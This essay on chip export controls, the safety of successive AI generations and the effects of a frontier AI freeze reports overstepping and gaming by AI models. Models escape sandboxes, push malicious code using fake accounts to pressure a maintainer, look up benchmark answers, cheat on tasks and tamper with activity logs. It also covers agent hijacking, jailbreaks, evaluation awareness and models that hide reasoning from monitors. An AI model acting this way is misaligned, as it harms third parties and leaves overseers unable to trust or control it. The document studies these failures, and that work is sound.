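Under the 2022 rules, American companies needed a licence to sell China an AI chip that exceeded set limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. The government would normally refuse to grant one. Other rules covered the machines that make advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip plants. Nvidia, the main supplier, responded by selling China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on about 2,000 H800s. The United States had already closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of connection speed. The government has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government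 received a quarter of the proceeds.

The controls have no safety exemption, and one would be hard to write because a chip bought for safety tests can also train a stronger model. An American cloud company could instead rent out computing power for safety work and monitor how customers use it, but a Chinese developer would then have to run its unreleased models on a foreign company's machines.

Some restricted chips may reach China despite the controls. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the White House accused Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, of using banned Nvidia chips. Outsiders therefore don't know how short of computing power any particular Chinese developer is, so it is difficult to link a fault in its models to a shortage.

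### How far Chinese models trail

Most leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning that their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so anyone can run or alter a copy. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but they trail the best closed American models.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the gap at about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

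Later models came a little closer. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Beijing company Z.ai released it in June 2026. It roughly matched an American model from six months earlier, and in hacking it matched one from four months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it in July, according to joint tests by the British and American governments reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

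These figures measure the lag but not how much of it the controls caused. American companies were already ahead in 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for the company than money, so the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat. But a shortage of chips gives developers a reason to use them more efficiently. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them.

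Another way to save computing power is *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. A distilled model could look strong on popular benchmarks but lack skills that the stronger model's owner hides from users.

### Why a shortage might reduce safety

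Safety work takes computing power because developers attack their own models, train them to resist the attacks that succeed, and run filters alongside them once customers are using them. If a safety programme takes 10 units of computing power, it uses 2.5% of the supply of a company with 400 units, but 10% of the supply of a company with 100. The company with 100 units may decide that this is too much to give up while it is behind.

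That example assumes that safety work takes a fixed amount of computing power. If the amount grows in proportion to the size of the model or the number of users, a smaller company spends the same share of its computing power on safety as a larger one, and the shortage by itself gives it no more reason to cut back. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also takes far less computing power than training the model itself. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for long testing programmes than for basic refusals.

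Being behind a rival may matter more than being short of chips, since it gives a developer a reason to skip even cheap checks.

### What the race models predict

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states competing to build a powerful military technology. Each state has a given research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down:

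performance = capability − safety

The state with the higher performance is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. In a disaster, both states receive 0. If the technology succeeds, the winner receives 1 and the loser receives 1 minus its *enmity*. A state with an enmity of 1 therefore considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

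The odds of winning depend on the lead in performance and on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory:

odds of winning = e^(decisiveness × lead in performance)

Take a decisiveness of 4 and full enmity, and suppose each state knows the other's capability. Each state wants to maximise its safety times its chance of winning. A little calculus gives its best choice, up to a maximum of 1:

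safety = 1 ÷ (4 × rival's chance of winning)

Solving this for both states at once gives the following results.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 75% | 38% | 67% | 38% |
| 0.94 | 100% | 33% | 75% | 17% |

As the gap widens, the trailing state takes more risk, as critics of chip controls fear. But the chance of disaster falls by two thirds, because the leader can take more precautions and usually wins. A restriction could therefore make the world safer even while making the trailing state's technology less safe.

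This result depends on how the leader uses its advantage. If the leader in the last row kept its safety at 50% and used its whole advantage to go faster, the laggard's best response would be to cut its own safety to about 26%. The chance of disaster would then be 51%, slightly higher than in an even race. Chip controls therefore give American developers an opportunity to be careful, and the benefit depends on whether they take it.

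The table is also based on the assumption that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. This doesn't describe AI models well, since companies in both countries release theirs to the public. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser affects safety, and find that the danger grows with the loser's share of influence over safety. That weakens the case for export controls that make the side that is behind careless.

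In the model, two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI estimated from its tests that the gap was eight months. An American official who believed DeepSeek's figures would think the race was much closer, and might press American companies to hurry.

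Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a longer race in which technical knowledge grows partly by chance. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands the risks better. A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or could accept its rival's victory. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and fairly capable, because it can still win, but only by deploying before it understands the risks well. The risk falls if such a laggard catches up.

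By this reasoning, controls that left Chinese developers many years behind might be safer than controls that left them slightly behind. The model doesn't express gaps in months, so it doesn't show whether an eight-month gap is large enough to be safer. Enmity is just as hard to measure. Chinese companies also compete mostly for customers, and a company that comes second can still make good money, so they should be less desperate than the states in either model.

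### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

The most alarming measurements come from CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get a model past its refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests in that test, while the American models answered 8%.

CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or other material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that in one hijacking task, the older DeepSeek R1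 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests and the American models in 4%.

A Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better in CAISI's tests in July 2026. The testers hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. They used the most effective of 31 published attacks for each model and task, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models.

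Its refusals were less consistent. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks where CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software without saying why. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

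In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks either. The tests covered only hacking, so they don't show how well the model resists hijacking. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

Independent testers have also examined GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the most of any open model the firm has tested, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes the same evaluation. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's skill at writing attack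 code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Most of these later results reflect the models' capability more than their developers' carelessness. A model that hacks better does more harm when its safeguards fail, but its hacking score is weak evidence of how much effort the developer put into safeguards. Ignoring instructions is closer to a safety failure, but it isn't limited to Chinese models, as OpenAI's escaped model showed in June.

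Chinese developers have done some safety testing. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a modified model, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If that is true, DeepSeek's original weakness was fairly easy to repair in China under the same chip controls.

### Open weights, business and the law

Open weights explain part of the difference between Chinese and American models. A company that runs its own closed model can add filters that check each request and answer. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without filters, and can also train away its refusals. In the 2026 tests, CAISI left the American companies' filters on and ran the Chinese models without any. This fairly represents what an attacker would encounter, but it makes Chinese training look worse than it would if all the models were tested without filters.

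Open weights can't explain the whole gap in 2025, because one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight too. If the 8% was a plain average over all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the malicious requests, even if the other three refused them all. That maximum is about a third of DeepSeek's rate. OpenAI had more computing power than DeepSeek, so this comparison is consistent with the shortage hypothesis, but it is equally consistent with OpenAI caring more about refusals.

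Comparing Chinese developers with one another is more informative, since the same national controls apply to all of them. The US government put Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, on a trade blacklist in January 2025, which restricted it more than DeepSeek. Yet Z.ai's later model GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than any other open model CAISI tested. GLM-5.2 is newer than the DeepSeek models of 2025, so some of its advantage may come from general progress. But a shortage of chips didn't prevent Z.ai from making its agents hard to hijack.

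Commercial priorities fit the uneven pattern better. Companies that buy AI agents want them to resist hijacking, because a hijacked agent can give away the buyer's passwords. Fewer customers pay for a model that refuses to write attack code, and security researchers often want a model that will write it. Z.ai published no results of its own on safeguards or hijacking when it released GLM-5.2. Running such tests once takes little computing power compared with training a model, so the omission probably reflects what the company thought buyers would look for.

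Chinese law gives developers other priorities. CAISI found in late 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Moonshot had evidently controlled how the model answered in Chinese on subjects that matter to Chinese regulators. This is good evidence that Chinese companies have the resources to shape their models' behaviour, and they seem to have used them where the government required it.

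The results also depend on the choice of tests, and CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to dominate. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, saying that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates*. It has also published results that favoured Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. A slightly unfair choice of questions can't explain a difference between 94% and 8%, but smaller differences deserve more suspicion, particularly when the questions are secret.

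None of these tests isolates the effect of chip controls. That would require comparing developers with similar customers, laws and release policies but different amounts of computing power, or following one developer as its chip supply changed. The public evidence suggests that some Chinese models are less safe than American ones, and that the chip shortage is at most a minor cause.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

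Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, does not fit the shortage hypothesis well. The company released it in October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data and, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), from the exercises used in reinforcement learning. Constantin gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
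| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot said it didn't want to publish the weights of a model that was better at hacking than any existing open model. The figures fit this aim, since the cuts kept its model behind DeepSeek's, which it would otherwise have overtaken. Moonshot also used some of its computing power to train a version for comparison, which a company desperate to save chips would probably not have done.

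Removing dangerous material from the training data is a sensible safeguard for open-weight models. A user can train away a refusal fairly easily, but has to find data and computing power to teach the model a skill it never learned. The removal seems to reduce ordinary usefulness only slightly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

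The rest of the training would have raised the model's hacking ability by 57.2 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore safer than the model Moonshot would otherwise have released, but much more useful to attackers than Kimi K3. The first comparison is the right one for judging Moonshot's effort, but a hospital worried about its computers would care more about the change since last summer.

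Moonshot may also have had reasons other than safety. The company was under pressure from Washington over its chips, and looking responsible could help it keep foreign customers. The week before the release, China had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and limiting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. Moonshot must have filtered its data before that announcement, but it may have known the proposal was coming. If the White House was right about the banned chips, Moonshot may have been less short of computing power than its rivals, which would make it a weaker counterexample.

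In another case, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That is a substantial delay for a company only months behind its rivals, but Irregular's later results suggest that it wasn't enough to make the model follow instructions reliably.

### Denial as a capability gets cheaper

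Critics of the controls could accept all this and still doubt that denying computing power can work for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between government attempts to control the frontier models of the day and attempts to control a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid.

Training the best model costs more every year, so only a few organisations can do it, and a government can watch them. But the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. If the computing power needed to produce a dangerous skill costs $100 million today and that cost drops by three quarters each year, it will be about $1.6 million after three years, which thousands of companies and many criminals could pay. To keep the skill from spreading, a government would have to track smaller and smaller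 chip purchases by more and more people.

Toner compares controlling a fixed AI capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, so nuclear controls could stay focused on a few rare materials, but controls on a fixed AI capability would become more invasive and less effective each year.

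Chip export controls might also make deployed models less safe. Tracking every small cluster of chips would affect universities and security firms that test open models for faults, as well as the people the government wanted to stop. It would probably also lead some developers to work in secret.

This is an argument against indefinite denial, not against today's chip controls. Toner thinks export controls are useless for keeping eight chips out of someone's basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. She also supports modest delays in the spread of dangerous skills, because they create what she calls an *adaptation buffer*, a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For example, defenders could train power grid operators or use the best closed models to improve defensive software.

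The buffer is more useful the longer it lasts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, matched its hacking ability in June. Four months is enough to fix many known software flaws, but probably not enough for a power company to replace old equipment that can't be updated. Chip controls can extend that time only while they slow the developers who publish their models, and Chinese developers have kept finding ways to do more with the chips they have.

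## Whether newer AI models are safer than the ones they replace

A freeze on frontier AI development would leave today's models in service, perhaps for years. If each generation is safer than the last, people would have to keep using the more dangerous one. The nuclear test ban had a similar effect, helping to keep conventional explosive in some American missile warheads instead of a safer kind. AI companies release new models every few months and repeat many of the same tests, so model generations are easier to compare than warheads.

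A newer model might be safer because it makes fewer ordinary errors, such as false statements and failed tasks. It might also resist misuse better, take fewer unauthorised actions, or be easier for people to oversee. These four kinds of safety didn't all change in the same direction in 2025 and 2026.

### Ordinary errors and general capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues warned in *Safetywashing* that many supposed tests of AI safety mostly measured how capable a model was. They combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked how closely various safety scores followed it. Truthfulness scores rose strongly with capability. So did knowledge that could help someone make weapons, which made stronger models look more dangerous. Other safety scores had little connection with capability.

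The models in that study are long out of date, but the distinction still matters for a freeze. Freezing capability would prevent safety gains that come only from greater capability, while gains that come from a separate method might still be added to older models.

Accuracy depends partly on capability. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from the American company Anthropic, beat every other model tested on factual recall but ranked 15th on a measure of how well models avoid giving wrong answers when they could admit ignorance. A model can know more than another and still make more false statements. If it knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly at the rest, it makes ten false statements, while a model that knows 70 and admits ignorance on 25 of the other 30 makes at most five.

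Cheating on tasks has fallen sharply in some tests. In a test of operating a computer, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 3.8% of tasks when instructed not to, compared with 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The figures come from *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview.

Newer models haven't become steadily more honest. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false.

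Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was much more useful to biologists than its predecessors but made some of the same mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Mythos 5.2 still cited barely relevant papers and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A scientist who relies on it for more of a project could therefore end up with more errors in total, even if each task contains fewer.

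### Resistance to misuse

Protection against misuse improved in 2025. British government testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Much of this protection comes from separate filters. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions: Fable, which has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos, which has fewer and is available only to approved organisations. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

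Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the filters have become better at recognising harmless requests, which is good for users but doesn't make the model any safer. The number of blocked requests alone can't show whether the filters also miss dangerous requests more often.

When Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead if it concerns cybersecurity, and Opus 5 if it concerns biology. Anthropic therefore treats these older, less capable models as the safer choice in those fields. A less capable model may do less harm even if attackers succeed against it more often.

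### Unauthorised actions

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack a simulated network. The testers deliberately gave it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

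Such incidents seem to be rare, though models don't often have the opportunity. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found four cases besides the one at AISI in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

Newer Claude models do much better in tests that tempt them to reach outside a weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment that is supposed to limit which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from one set of more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 39% of the time. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 5.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

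O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe a separate, more detailed test in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Siren gives a model a routine software task in one of 26 weakened sandboxes, with something just outside the sandbox that would make the task easier. The instructions never include permission to leave. Some scenarios add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Anthropic ran six models through more than 1,700 of these scenarios without its products' usual safeguards.

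Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from *misaligned use*, which means using what is inside it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows.

| Model | Misaligned use | Misaligned use with added safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% | 0.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models | 0.6–1.6% | 0% |

The newer models still reached outside their environment in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they rarely abused what they found. Anthropic warns that these rates measure how models behave when tempted, not how often they escape in ordinary use.

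### Training, capability or suspicion of a test

Greater capability is unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement, though it could in principle have helped, since a stronger model can better understand what its instructions imply. Haiku 5.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest line and is presumably less capable than Mythos 5, yet its rate of misaligned use was at most a sixteenth of Mythos 5's.

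*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic isn't certain what caused the improvement. The company's researchers think that training examples and exercises that teach models to respect boundaries may have helped, along with factors they haven't yet identified.

The models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a broad behavioural audit in which investigators examined the internal workings of Claude models. The investigators judged that in 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In a separate AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.

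A rough calculation shows how much these figures might matter. Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves as often as Mythos 5 did:

expected misbehaviour = (1 − share of runs with suspicion) × 39%

If the model suspects a test in 43% of runs, the expected rate is 22%, far above the 3.1% that Anthropic measured, so suspicion would explain less than half of the drop. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the expected rate is 1.6%, and suspicion could explain all of the drop. The 96% figure is probably too high for this purpose, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Neither the 43% nor the 96% figure comes from the sandbox test.

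Comparing two other models is more reassuring. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored 35% and 36% for test awareness in the audit, but their rates of misaligned use in Siren differed by a factor of about eight or more. Something other than test awareness must explain most of that difference, unless Siren looks much more like a test to Opus 5.5 than the audit did.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

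The two organisations that investigated the incident disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Training is probably the larger cause, but Anthropic could settle more of the question by measuring how the models' behaviour changes when they don't suspect a test. cheema complains that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect.

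New Claude models have not always been safer than earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, rated the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Comparing released models may also overstate how reliably development improves safety, because a company can hold back a model that does badly in its safety tests.

### Models that are harder to monitor

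Companies often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions and sometimes its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described reading the chain of thought as a promising but possibly fragile way to detect an intent to misbehave.

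The opportunity seems to be shrinking. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might degrade. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One such property is the need to write out difficult reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them show their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although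 they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an even newer model whose developer AISI didn't name. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

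The 45% figure excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. An earlier model that never refused and succeeded 15% of the time would have escaped unnoticed about as often. The newer model was better at avoiding detection but refused more often, and these two changes could roughly cancel out.

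The same reasoning applies to unauthorised actions:

unnoticed misbehaviour = chance of misbehaving × chance of going unnoticed

The table combines Anthropic's sandbox rates with AISI's monitoring rates. They come from different tests, so the results are only illustrative.

| Case | Misbehaves | Goes unnoticed if it does | Unnoticed misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 39% | 15% | 5.9% |
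| Newer model, as measured | 3.1% | 45% | 1.4% |
| Newer model, if it behaves worse outside tests | 13% | 45% | 5.9% |

The newer model is about four times as safe by this standard, based on the measured rates. That advantage would disappear if the model misbehaved about four times as often in real use as in tests, and the evidence on test awareness doesn't rule this out.

According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their written reasoning remained transparent in those cases. The evaluation group METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully falsified their reasoning.

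凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves. If growing capability drives these trends, a freeze would preserve a safety property that newer generations are losing.

### Low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. A main claim was that they probably lacked strong covert capabilities, the ability to do harmful things undetected. The report also acknowledged that its assessment could be wrong if awareness of tests was more common than Anthropic believed, or if abilities or tendencies changed suddenly as models grew.

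The claim about covert capabilities matters a great deal for a freeze on capability research, because limited capability is the one protection that disappears as models improve. Anthropic also relied on its safeguards, which it thought would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knew about. But to the extent that risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each more capable generation reduces the safety margin, and better training and monitoring have to make up for the loss.

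A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, says the model was the best-aligned the company had released but also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It could do more harm when it misbehaved, its methods were harder for people to follow, and its usefulness encouraged people to supervise it less, which is a form of risk compensation.

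Capability has since grown further. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in Anthropic's test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. A Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 when searching for flaws in Firefox. The rate of misbehaviour in the sandbox test fell about 13-fold, from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. This fall would outweigh the extra danger only if misbehaviour by Mythos 5.2 does less than about 13 times as much harm on average as misbehaviour by Mythos 5. That seems likely for everyday mistakes, but nobody has a good estimate for the rare catastrophic ones.

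Anthropic still rates the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. Mowshowitz also thinks such assessments ultimately rest on impressions, because the companies gather a lot of data without saying which results would change their rating.

### What older models could gain during a freeze

Siren gives unusually direct evidence that an old model can become safer without being replaced. Anthropic named the type of sandbox in the model's instructions and listed six rules, including one to stop and say so when a task needed something the model hadn't been given. This alone made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by at most six percentage points, so unclear permission seems to have been a bigger problem than pressure.

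Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and added a system that checks each action before it runs. With all three measures, Mythos 5 misused outside material in 0.1% of scenarios, less often than Mythos 5.2 did without them. Anthropic had used Siren to tune the action checks, so this result probably somewhat overstates the measures' combined effect. A freeze would not have prevented Anthropic from adding any of them.

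| Improvement | Could existing models get it during a freeze? |
| --- | --- |
| Clear limits, reporting tools and checks on actions | Yes |
| Better filters against misuse | Yes |
| More secure sandboxes and monitoring | Yes |
| Training to respect boundaries | Only if the freeze allows further training of existing models |
| Broader knowledge and fewer failed tasks | Partly, through better tools and limited retraining |
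| Finding software flaws that current models miss | Mostly not |

Training to respect boundaries is the most important uncertain case. It probably produced most of the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and developers could presumably apply similar lessons to an older model. They could still do this under a ban on training larger models, but not under a ban on all further training. Even where retraining is allowed, a company might gain less from it than from building a new model with the same methods, and the public evidence doesn't show whether it would.

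A freeze would most clearly give up the safety gains that depend on greater capability, such as fewer factual errors, fewer botched tasks and the discovery of flaws that attackers might otherwise find first. But it would also avoid further growth in the reasoning that models do without writing it down, and in the harm a misbehaving model can do.

Improvements to old models would also reach only some users. A company can update the instructions and filters of a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Those people would have to install the safer version themselves, and the ones who want to misuse the model have no reason to install it.

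## What a halt on frontier AI development would do to safety research

During a freeze, developers could still give their existing models better filters and clearer instructions, and monitor them more closely. They might find it harder to learn how to make stronger models safe, which they would need to know before the freeze could end. How much harder depends on which research the freeze allows, and proposals differ widely on this.

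### What the proposals would restrict

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a full halt. Member countries would promise not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Non-members would lose access to the chips and factories that could help produce it. The draft borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but goes further, since members must also "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to stop anyone else.

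The treaty divides restricted research into banned work and controlled work, which can continue under monitoring. In the 2026 paper on verifying such rules, Scher assumes that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier capability research but could keep serving existing models. Scher deliberately doesn't specify where to draw the line between permitted and banned research. Work that might be banned includes research on general capabilities, better AI chips, and methods for training a model across many scattered computers, since those methods would make secret projects harder to find.

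Officials would decide the mixed cases. Scher envisages an inspection body, perhaps with staff from member governments. Laboratories would register controlled research in advance and submit the results before publishing them, much as medical researchers get an ethics board's approval for experiments on people. Automated review could speed this up. But Scher admits that the later effects of research are hard to predict, and that even well-meaning governments could harm permitted research by applying the rules badly. An official who approved a dangerous project would probably face more blame than one who blocked a useful one, so officials might often refuse safety projects they were unsure about.

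An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), relied on limiting computing power. Its preamble supports research on monitoring AI hardware without invading privacy, which would help inspectors but wouldn't make a model safer.

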